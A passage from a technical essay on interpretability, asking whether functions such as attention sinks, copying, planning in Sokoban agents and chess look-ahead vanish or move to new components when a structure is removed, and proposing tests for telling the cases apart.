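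Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those with the pointer had four heads that showed an induction pattern on random 64-token sequences, each repeated once, while the ordinary ones had between 13 and 15. The models with the pointer also copied better. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention did worse than uniform guessing on the repeated half, although it had trained on longer texts. Its counterpart with the pointer was almost perfect.

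Godey and Artzi infer that the pointer takes over copying from the heads. Sinks also became rarer in the gating experiments once the model had a dedicated component for their function. Probably only the second half of the copying process moved to the pointer. To select "Potter" after "Harry", the pointer still needs a vector that records which token came before "Potter", and the earlier layers have to supply it. Switching off the pointer in a trained model would show how much copying the remaining heads can do alone.

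The model's overall improvement is weaker evidence, because predictions got better even for tokens that the model did not copy. When Godey and Artzi blocked the training signal from the pointer to the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. They think the pointer helps mainly by giving the earlier layers a clearer training signal, which is a different function from copying.

"Copying" may also be too broad a description of the function. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The second kind of head can still carry a meaning forward, but it can't reproduce a string of nonsense tokens, so that function is lost.

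### Planning without a planning module

Programs that plan usually have a model of their surroundings and a procedure for searching through possible futures, and designers had thought this structure necessary. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents that had neither, purely by trial and error.

Guez and colleagues' main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The most successful agent, called DRC, used a stack of three general-purpose memory modules and ran the stack three times before each move. They compared DRC with other general networks and with networks whose design imitates a planning method.

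| Network | Planning structure in the design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulation of future states | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Step-by-step calculation of values | 56% |

Good scores alone don't show that DRC plans. The convolutional network solved 92% of the levels with no memory from one move to the next, so a large set of learned rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into an empty corner, may be enough for most of them.

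Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its internal workings. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. DRC, trained on levels with four boxes, lost 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven, while a smaller version lost 18.5. When they made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the harder levels. They had selected these levels by discarding any that a small network without memory could solve.

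Waiting helps the agent even though the picture doesn't change, which is hard to explain if the agent only looks up a response to what it sees. But this doesn't prove that the agent compares possible futures. The extra steps might only give more time to heuristics that need several passes over the board.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a consensus that DRC forms an internal representation of its future states and actions, which simple probes can read. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to recover plans from an agent trained on levels with four boxes, and found that the plans still connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six. The paper suggests that the agent searches for routes between boxes and targets, a procedure that would extend naturally to more boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*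 also analyses the network's weights and changing activity to explain how the network builds a plan.

This makes relocation more plausible than absence in Sokoban, if "relocation" includes cases where a module performs a function in one design and general-purpose weights perform it in another. Nobody removed a planning module from DRC. The identified parts of the network that hold and extend a plan are better evidence that some structure carries out the planning function than the agent's success at the game is.

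### Look-ahead in a chess network

A probe can show that information is present even if the network never uses it. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the information and see whether the output changes.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through continuations, but its policy network can also propose a move directly from the current position. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can change what it has stored about a particular square.

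"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that changing Leela's activations on the squares of the best future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the next move. It also identifies attention heads that passed information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. The interventions are the most important part of this evidence, since a probe might work out part of the answer itself.

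Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also seems to consider several lines of play, and its look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

The choice of positions limits how far these results extend. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering future moves. They wanted cases where simple heuristics were unlikely to succeed. This is a sensible way to show that look-ahead exists, but it can't show how often the network relies on it. In quieter positions, the network might play well using heuristics alone.

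Jenner and colleagues describe their findings as an "existence proof", which seems about right. The findings support the view that some of the work of an explicit search takes place inside the policy network, but not that the network has replaced the search.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally before something else overrides it. The paper concludes that learned priors (general preferences about which moves are good) can override look-ahead. The network's move, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about whether it looked ahead.

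## When two mechanisms count as the same function

Whether a chess network has taken over part of a search depends on what counts as searching. Attention sinks raise the same problem, but it is easier to state precisely because we know the mathematics of the sink and its substitutes.

### Three descriptions of one sink

A first-token sink fits at least three descriptions:

- *No-op*: the head adds nothing to the current token for this query.
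- *Parking*: attention that no token deserves goes somewhere harmless.
- *Extreme key*: the first token has a key that outscores the others for almost every query. (The key is extreme in its direction, not its length.)

All three can be true of the same head. The table shows which remain true when the head relies fully on a substitute.

| Description | Register | Sink logit | Output gate | ReLU attention |
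|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Yes, if the register's value is near zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parking | Yes, on the register | Only if a term in the denominator counts as a place | No | No |
| Extreme key | No | No | No | No |

A closed output gate discards what the head computes, so it doesn't matter where the head attends. ReLU attention leaves no excess to put on a sink. Someone who replaces sinks with gates could therefore report that the function survived or that it disappeared, depending on how they describe the function.

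The extreme-key description is the easiest to reject as a function, because it names the first token and so rules out relocation by definition.

Parking describes a step inside the head, even though it doesn't name a token. Later layers receive only the head's output, so they can't respond differently to two heads that produce the same output for every input, wherever those heads attend. So if a function is what a structure does for the rest of the network, the no-op is the function and parking is a way of achieving it. This doesn't hold for a broadcast sink, whose value is part of the output. Parking also matters to an engineer deciding which tokens to keep in the cache.

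Even the no-op description doesn't specify when the head should add nothing. One could narrow it to "adds nothing when no available token matches the query". A register, a sink logit and ReLU attention can all do this within one head, but an output gate can't always, as in Gemma's apostrophe head. One could also widen the description to "keeps the tokens' vectors from becoming alike", which would include a broadcast sink. Whether a gate is a full or partial substitute can therefore depend on the description chosen, even when the network is the same.

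### Multiple realization

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If the theory were true, every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, would need to share one particular physical state, which Putnam thought unlikely. He proposed that a state is pain because of its role, meaning how it relates to the organism's inputs, behaviour and other states. *Multiple realization* is the idea that different physical states can play the same role.

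Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences*. People can pay each other with strings of shells, banknotes or cheques. These payments have no interesting physical property in common, but economists can generalize about all of them.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that arguments for multiple realizability describe mental states in less detail than brain states. Hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus are the same state only if we ignore many differences in how the two animals behave. If we ignored as much detail about their brains, those might look alike too.

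Their objection applies well to sinks and gates. "The head adds nothing" describes a function coarsely, while "the first token's key points along most queries" describes a mechanism in fine detail. If we describe function and mechanism coarsely, a zero-value sink and an output gate share both, since each multiplies a weighted average by a number between 0 and 1. In a finer description they share neither, because the sink responds to how well the keys match and the gate responds to the current token. They have the same function but different mechanisms only when we describe the function more coarsely than the mechanism.

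That doesn't make the claim worthless, but it needs conditions. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) give four in *The Multiple Realization Book*. In simplified form, two things realize the same function differently if:

1. They belong to the same kind when we classify them by function.
2. They belong to different kinds when we classify them by mechanism.
3. The differences in mechanism are among the features that enable them to perform the function.
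4. Those differences don't merely account for variation in how well, or in what way, members of the kind perform it.

Corkscrews are Shapiro's standard example. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one don't meet the third condition, because both metals contribute the same thing, rigidity. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two toothed arms do meet it, because they pull the cork in different ways.

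By these conditions, moving a sink from the first token to a register isn't multiple realization. Both attract attention with a high-scoring key and add little because their value is small. Unlike the register, the first token stands for a word, but Xiao and colleagues' test with line breaks suggests that this hardly affects how they work. A sink logit is nearly the same case, since it keeps the extra term in the softmax denominator and drops a value vector that contributed almost nothing.

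An output gate is a better candidate. A sink reduces the output by competing with the other tokens for attention, whereas a gate scales the finished average. The two differ in the step that makes the output small, so the gate meets the third condition. It meets the fourth only if our functional description leaves out what causes the head to switch off. If the description includes the cause, the sink and the gate belong to different functional kinds, and the first condition fails. ReLU attention also qualifies under the coarser description, because it removes the competition between tokens.

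Relocation is broader than multiple realization because it requires only a new carrier. A sink that moves to a register has relocated even though it works as before. The distinction matters in practice because a mechanism that hasn't changed probably has the same weaknesses. For example, a sink logit shares the first-token sink's weakness on long texts, while an output gate doesn't have it in the same form.

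### Finding any function in any network

A function can also be described so loosely that it never disappears. Putnam himself later argued, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that without limits on how we match physical states to computational ones, every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple kind of abstract computer).

Researchers have a method meant to prevent explanations of a neural network that have nothing to do with its internal workings. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which warns against such "just-so" stories, presents the theory behind the method as a common language for interpretability research. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, a researcher chooses an intermediate variable in the algorithm and a map that links it to part of the network's activity. They run the network on two inputs and replace that part of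 its activity in one run with the corresponding activity from the other. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should match the one the algorithm gives when the variable's value is swapped in the same way. The score is the share of swaps for which the two answers agree.

The method depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some pattern of activity in the layer would produce each possible answer. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and set the layer's activity so that the remaining layers give that answer. The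 researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. In one test, two people find something, one gives it to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first records who the giver is. With a flexible map, which is itself a neural network, the score was 100% for language models with random, untrained weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score with the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The score with a linear map, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, followed the model's real ability much more closely.

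The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. In another task, even the flexible map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only copied part of its input, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

Suppose a gated network has no sinks and someone insists that its off switches have moved elsewhere. If they may use any map to look for the switches, they can probably find an "off" variable in the network's activity, even if the network is untrained, so no result could count against their claim.

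Strict criteria don't always produce a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, for instance:

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (B \land \lnot A)$$

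The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could enumerate every subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the transplant test perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network in total.

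The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and the counts may not carry over to language models. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't seem to guarantee a single explanation.

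These results make it risky to assume that a function has a single carrier. The full network may not rely on a given subnetwork, even if that subnetwork can compute XOR on its own. Many of the 85 subnetworks probably overlap, but where two don't, a researcher might remove one and see no loss because the other was already computing XOR. The function would not have moved in that case, because it had two carriers from the start.

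### Keeping the claim testable

Unlike most functions that researchers look for inside networks, the no-op can be checked without a learned map, by measuring the length of the vector that a head adds to each token. An untrained head wouldn't be expected to add almost nothing to some tokens and a lot to others, so the claim that a new network has the no-op could be false. It helps to decide in advance how small an output must be and for which tokens, because otherwise the definition of "almost nothing" could be adjusted to fit whatever the new network does.

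Functions such as planning or tracking position usually need a map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, though they admit they can't formally justify this preference. Some of their linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map can contribute part of the answer. Their experiments also suggest checking that the same method fails on an untrained network, and that a map fitted to some inputs works on inputs of a different kind.

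Méloux and colleagues discuss another restriction, that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out. Someone who claims that gates took over the no-op should also be able to say why the remaining first-token attention isn't doing it. The researchers doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a completely different one may use only one more neuron. They also consider a more pragmatic view, which accepts several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. This view is attractive for removal experiments, which can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result for every removal.

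### What selection theorems say about parts

Some researchers have tried to prove that any successful system must have a certain structure. John Wentworth calls such results *selection theorems*. They concern the kinds of agent that a process such as evolution or training will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem may not settle whether a particular structure is necessary. Wentworth's introduction to the idea, *Selection Theorems* (2021), notes that a theorem may cover only one aspect of an agent, and one of its examples implies very little about internal architecture.

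The best-known ancestor of these results is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that acts on a system to make the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever is more common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal one therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions lead to that outcome, switching between them is needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has one action for each state:

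$$h: S \to R$$

In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from the set of system states $S$ to the set of actions $R$. A two-line table that maps a cold room to heating and a hot room to cooling would count. A regulator that took the same action in every state would also count, if that were optimal.

The conclusion therefore concerns the regulator's behaviour. If an engineer removed a module labelled "model" and the device regulated just as well, its actions could still be a function of the system's state, as the theorem requires. Conant and Ashby themselves warn that one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports more than 1,700 citations of their paper and continuing debate about whether it shows what its title claims.

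*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that the original theorem shows only that a good regulator is equivalent to one that uses a model. It adds conditions under which the regulator must contain a model. Under these conditions, the regulator receives information, stores a summary, and then receives more information that determines which decision it faces. It must decide optimally while storing as little as possible.

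For example, suppose the regulator sees ten tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at first. Later it can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads, at a price it doesn't yet know. After $h$ heads, the probability of another is $(h+1)/12$, which is 0.417 for four heads and 0.5 for five. At a price of 0.45, the regulator should buy the ticket after five heads but not after four, so its memory must distinguish the two cases. For any two different counts of heads, there is a price at which it should buy after the higher count but not the lower. The order of the tosses never affects the decision, so the smallest sufficient memory distinguishes the 11 possible counts instead of all 1,024 sequences.

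In general, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first information. It can encode them in any form, such as the number of heads or the number of tails. This conclusion applies to a specific part, the memory between the two stages. If someone erased that memory and the regulator still made optimal decisions, the information must have reached the decision by another route, and the theorem's assumptions wouldn't describe that regulator. But the theorem assumes a memory channel from the start, so it doesn't show that training would create a separate memory module. Ordinary training also doesn't force a network to store only the minimum information needed.

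Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a conclusion that sounds as if it concerns a part. Their "world model" is a set of estimates of $P$, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. They consider agents that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ successive subgoals, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that one can recover each probability from such an agent's choices with an error of at most

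$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. For 5,001 steps it is at most 0.01.

The recovery method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time and the agent will try it ten times. The agent can aim for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent therefore aims for more than $r$ when $r$ is six and for at most $r$ when $r$ is seven. We can infer from this switch that the action succeeds roughly 70% of the time.

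The method uses only the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation for each goal, so it works without access to the agent's internals. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. That is right if "model" means recoverable information, but it doesn't follow that a designer has to build a world-model module. An agent could lose such a module in a redesign and still meet the performance condition after retraining, in which case the theorem guarantees that its policy still encodes the probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent no longer meets the condition.

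Unlike an unrestricted map, the result isn't empty, because the same recovery method applies to every qualifying agent without being fitted to a particular network. It also has clear exceptions. An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent. Their main proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove that assumption.

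*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. On this account, the model belongs to a valid interpretation of the whole agent, so there may be no separate model component to remove.

Ran-Milo's theorem about attention sinks is a useful contrast because it names a pattern in the attention weights.

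| Result | What must exist | Could success without a module count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Actions that are a function of the system's state | No |
| Wentworth | A stored summary equivalent to the relevant probabilities | Yes, if the module is the only memory between the two stages |
| Richens and colleagues | A policy from which one can recover the environment's probabilities | No |
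| Ran-Milo | Almost all attention on the start token at certain positions | Yes, if the model is still one the theorem covers |

An experiment can't refute a valid proof, but it can show that the theorem doesn't describe the system being tested. If a one-head softmax model solved Ran-Milo's task almost perfectly without a sink, there would have to be a mistake in the proof or the test. The same result in a gated model wouldn't imply a mistake, because the theorem doesn't cover gates. Similarly, Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agent succeeded without a planning module, which doesn't conflict with the world-model theorem, and we can't use that theorem to determine whether the agent plans.

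## Tests that separate an absent function from a relocated one

To find out whether a function survived the loss of a structure, researchers have to look for the function itself, because neither a network's score nor a general theorem can settle the question. They can do this in six steps, starting with those that need only trained networks and leaving those that need new training runs until later to save compute.

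### 1. Define the function and set a threshold

A workable definition of the attention sink's function is that a head adds almost nothing to the residual stream for tokens where it has nothing useful to add. This definition doesn't require the first token or attention to be involved, so a sink, a gate or a head with tiny sigmoid weights could satisfy it.

Researchers should choose a numerical threshold for "almost nothing" before they examine the new network. The average length of a head's updates is a poor guide because it can be the same for a head that switches off and one that doesn't. For example, a head that adds a vector of length 1 to a tenth of the tokens and a vector of length 0.02 to the rest has an average of 0.118, as does a head that adds a vector of length 0.118 to every token. A better rule would count an update as a no-op if it is at most 5% as long as the head's 95th-percentile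 update. Under this rule, 90% of the first head's updates are no-ops and none of the second head's are. The rule would miss a head that does almost nothing on every token, so researchers should also compare each head's updates with those of the other heads in its layer.

A definition of the function that is too narrow or too loose can determine the result before any evidence is collected. Ran-Milo's trigger task is the clearest example of a precise definition for sinks, because it specifies the correct output at every position. Sun and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues set no such standard for their gated language models.

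### 2. Measure the function directly

The next step is to count how often heads in the original and the new network fall below the threshold. Each head should be measured after the matrix $W_O$, since only what leaves that matrix reaches the rest of the network. Separately trained networks don't have matching heads, so head 25 of layer 16 can't be expected to do the same job in both. One can still compare the overall counts, or look for heads that are idle on the same kind of text. The head that Guo and colleagues studied in Llama 2 was active on code and idle on Wikipedia articles, and a gated model might have heads like it.

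If the network without the structure has about as many idle heads as the original, the function probably survived. If it has far fewer, it may have lost the function, or its heads may now perform it together. Two heads can add large vectors that cancel each other, so the test should also measure each layer's combined update.

A short vector can also matter if later layers are sensitive to it. Researchers can check this by setting the supposedly idle updates to exactly zero and seeing whether the loss changes, as Guo and colleagues did with their Llama head. Self-repair by later layers could hide some of the effect.

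Researchers have done only part of this step for sinks. Qiu and colleagues found that gated heads had small outputs on average, but they did not count no-ops with and without gates.

### 3. Search for the new carrier

If heads in the new network still go idle, the next question is what makes their updates small. For a head with one output gate $g_i$ and a share $a_i$ of its attention on sinks whose values are zero, the update to token $i$ is

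$$u_i = g_i\,(1-a_i)\; W_O \sum_j \tilde a_{ij} v_j$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. If $g_i$ is 0.05 and $1-a_i$ is 0.9, the gate made the update small. If the two numbers are the other way round, the head still relies on a sink. If both are near 1, the explanation must lie in the values or in $W_O$. Doing this for every idle update would show how much of the function each candidate performs.

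Wang's sink-logit models in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* are an example of a search that found the relocated function. At 124 million parameters, the sink logits absorbed 31% of the attention, while the first token's share was 0.5%, compared with 6.0% in the ordinary model. The first token also lost the short value vector that had suited it to acting as a sink. Its value vector was 99% of the usual length, compared with 42% in the ordinary model.

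A search can fail because the researcher looks in the wrong place. A widely used software library omits the sink logit's share from the attention maps it returns for gpt-oss. Wang recovered that share by subtracting the sum of the returned weights from one, and found that in gpt-oss-20b the sink logits took 48% of the attention in layers with a short attention window and 34% in the others. A search can also miss sinks that form beyond the end of the test text, as may have happened with Sun and colleagues' late-position models.

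Researchers have done this step more than any other for sinks. Gu and colleagues' added keys and Wang's sink logits are both easily seen examples of a new carrier.

### 4. Intervene on the carrier

A gate that is closed whenever a head is idle may not be what makes it idle, because the head's output might be close to zero even without the gate. Researchers can check by forcing the gate open on the tokens where the head is idle. If the gate was keeping the head idle, the head will now add unwanted vectors and the loss should rise. If the loss hardly changes, either the gate wasn't blocking anything harmful or later layers compensated for the unwanted vectors.

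The loss could also rise just because the later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Adding vectors of the same size at tokens where the gates are already open, and comparing the results, would help to separate this effect from the effect of removing an off switch.

Swapping activity between examples is more informative than disrupting it, because the researcher can predict the result. For example, swapping the gate values of two idle tokens should make no difference, while giving an idle token the gate value of an active one should switch the head on.

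Fesser et al. performed both kinds of intervention on token sinks in image models. Neither Sun et al. nor Qiu et al. reported forcing gates open in their language models, although this would need no further training.

### A relocation followed from start to finish

Fesser and colleagues carried out most of these steps on a small task whose correct answer is known. It concerns broadcasting rather than the no-op, but the reasoning is the same. Each input has 32 tokens, and each token is a vector of 64 random numbers. The source is the token that extends furthest along a fixed direction $u$. Every position must output its own vector plus a rotated copy of the source's:

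$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j\; u\cdot x_j$$

The function is to get the source's content to every position. Without it, the average squared error would be close to 1, because the network would have to guess 64 numbers that each have a variance of about 1. An error far below 1 therefore shows that some part of the network performs the function.

The first test used a two-layer network that had only ordinary attention. Both layers attended strongly to the source, so attention maps suggested that both were carriers. Ablation didn't separate them either, because setting the source's value to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.048 to 4.37, and doing so in the second raised it to 3.07.

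They then replaced the source's value with the source's value from another example. If a layer carries the content, this should move every output by the difference between the two sources' rotated vectors. They compared the actual and expected changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.94 for the second layer and 0.16 for the first. The first layer mattered, perhaps because it helped to identify the source, but the second carried most of the content. Ablation alone might have led them to pick the wrong layer.

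The carrier isn't the same in every network trained on this task. Fesser and colleagues describe a solution in which the first layer did the broadcasting and most tokens in the second attended to themselves. A different carrier after retraining could therefore be due to chance. Researchers should train the original design several times before attributing a change in carrier to the removed structure.

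To move the function deliberately, they added the global pathway, which pools the tokens into one vector and adds it back at each position. The pathway alone did not change the attention pattern. In the second layer, the most-attended token still received 0.91 of the attention. They then penalized the part of the attention update that all tokens share, and the most-attended token's share of attention fell to 0.06 in both layers, about twice what uniform attention would give. The error was 0.144, compared with 0.140, so the network still carried the source's content to the other positions.

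In the penalized network, ablating attention had little effect, but ablating the pathway removed the shared update. Replacing the pathway's vector with one from another example moved the output in the expected direction (cosine similarity 0.89).

In a second version of the experiment, the pathway added exactly the same vector to every token. The penalized network had an error of 0.365. Removing the second layer's attention update left this unchanged, but removing its pathway raised it to 1.654. When the researchers swapped in another example's pathway vector and scored the output against the other example's source, the error was 0.369, so the network broadcast the other example's content almost as accurately as its own. Swapping the second layer's attention value had essentially no effect in the expected direction.

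This is strong evidence of relocation because it shows which component now performs the function and that the old one no longer does. The move slightly increased the error in this version, from 0.310 without the penalty. Before the penalty was added, attention and the pathway both contributed to the output. This partial move would not have been visible in an attention map, because attention to the source was almost the same as in the network with no pathway.

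The researchers built the new carrier themselves and pushed the function towards it, which made the carrier easy to find. The experiment is a useful positive control because it shows that the tests work when the answer is known.

### Recognizing a carrier by how it fails

Researchers can also identify a function by what it protects the network from. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang corrupted the values that heads read. For each head and text, he added interference to every value vector in the shortest quarter. The interference had the direction of a value that the same head had computed elsewhere, almost always in another text. At a dose of 0.4, it was 0.4 times as long as the head's median value. The table shows how much this raised the loss of models with 124 million parameters.

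| Design | Attention on the corrupted values | Dose 0.2 | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 0.018 | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.004 | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |

A sink logit can't clean a corrupted value, so Wang attributes its protection entirely to the head attending less to corrupted values. The sink-logit model gave these values 20/36 as much attention as the ordinary model did. If less attention has the same effect as a smaller dose, a dose of 0.4 should harm the sink-logit model about as much as a dose of 0.22 harms the ordinary model. Interpolating between the measured doses gives a loss increase of about 0.024, close to the observed 0.021, which makes Wang's explanation plausible.

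The model with the norm gate gave the corrupted values more attention than the ordinary model did, but at a dose of 0.4 the corruption did less than half as much damage. The gate was presumably weakening the corrupted values after the head attended to them.

The two value gates also fail in different ways. The norm gate closes on short vectors, so enough interference can open it by making a vector long. At a dose of 0.8, the model with this gate did worse than the ordinary model. The projection gate responds to direction, so interference along its learned direction should get through. In a test that corrupted half of the values at a dose of 0.4, interference along that direction raised the loss by 0.562, compared with 0.052 for a random direction. These failures help show which mechanism provides the protection, even when several designs protect about equally well at low doses.

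Some of the damage to the ordinary model probably comes from its sinks. A sink's value vector is short, so it is likely to be among the corrupted ones, and a head that attends to a corrupted sink is no longer idle. A sink logit avoids this problem because it has no value vector to corrupt. The same reasoning suggests a test for output gates, which Wang did not include. If closed gates provide the no-op, corrupting the values that a head reads should do little harm at tokens where its gate is closed, because the gate blocks the head's output whether or not the values are corrupted.

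The results come from one training run per design, but the differences at a dose of 0.4 are large, and the pattern was similar at 50 million parameters. The type of interference also matters. When Wang corrupted half of the values at that dose, interference copied from real values worsened the ordinary model's performance by 0.48, while random noise of the same length worsened it by only 0.032. A researcher who tried only random noise might have concluded that the model needed little protection.

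### 5. Retrain with the old and new carriers both blocked

Blocking one carrier at a time may never reduce performance if each can replace the other. Researchers therefore need to compare four networks: one with neither carrier blocked, one with only the first blocked, one with only the second blocked, and one with both blocked. If only the last performs worse, the task probably needs the function and either carrier can supply it. If all four perform equally well, the task may not need the function, or a third carrier may be supplying it.

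Research on feature importance faces a similar problem. Many methods are meant to identify the pixels that an image classifier relies on. One way to test them is to blank those pixels and measure the drop in accuracy, but the blanked images are unlike anything the classifier saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by blanking the pixels in the training images too and training a new classifier, a method called "remove and retrain". Blanking a random 90% of the pixels reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it.

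Hooker and colleagues give two possible reasons why accuracy might not drop after retraining. The model may not have used the removed features, or other features may hold the same information. They try to distinguish these by removing more and more features, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last of a redundant set is gone. Blocking two structures together, when both may carry the same information, follows the same logic. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one whose explanation they set out to test.

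A drop in accuracy can mislead as well. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed the importance maps before removing the pixels. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it made the retrained accuracy fall further, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. They attribute this to the test's bias toward blurry maps, which tend to remove solid patches. Blanking half of each bird photograph without any knowledge of the classifier left an accuracy of 71% when the blanked pixels were scattered at random, and 28% when they formed one random rectangle.

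The drop therefore partly measures how much the removal destroyed, including anything the original network didn't use. A test on carriers has the same weakness, because blocking two parts of a network may disrupt training in ways unrelated to their shared function. The test needs a control that disrupts training about as much but leaves the function alone. Şahin and colleagues used a similar control when they excluded the same number of random tokens from the loss.

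Fesser and colleagues ran into this difficulty with early versions of their penalty on image models. One version, which was also ten times as strong as the final one, rewarded shrinking the whole attention update, not just the part that tokens share. ImageNet accuracy fell from 66% to below 3% within one pass through the data, but this collapse doesn't show that the models needed to broadcast. In other pilot runs, the models reduced the penalty mostly by adjusting learned scaling factors, so their attention hardly changed and the penalty didn't block broadcasting.

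Researchers have tested parts of this step for attention sinks in language models. When Qiu and colleagues prevented the gates from closing, the first token kept nearly all its usual attention, so the sink returned once its replacement was blocked. Their model with RMSNorm on each head's output comes closest to blocking both, and it had a better perplexity than the original model.

However, that model could still have had a no-op. If an idle head always attends to the same sink, its normalized output always points in nearly the same direction, and training could make $W_O$ map that direction to zero. Measuring the updates after $W_O$ would show whether this happened.

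A more complete test would penalize any head update below the threshold, whatever made it small. This test wouldn't require finding every carrier first, although later layers could still learn to cancel the unwanted vectors. Ran-Milo expects a model to rebuild a penalized sink elsewhere, which is a good reason to target the function instead of one position.

### Lessons from genetics

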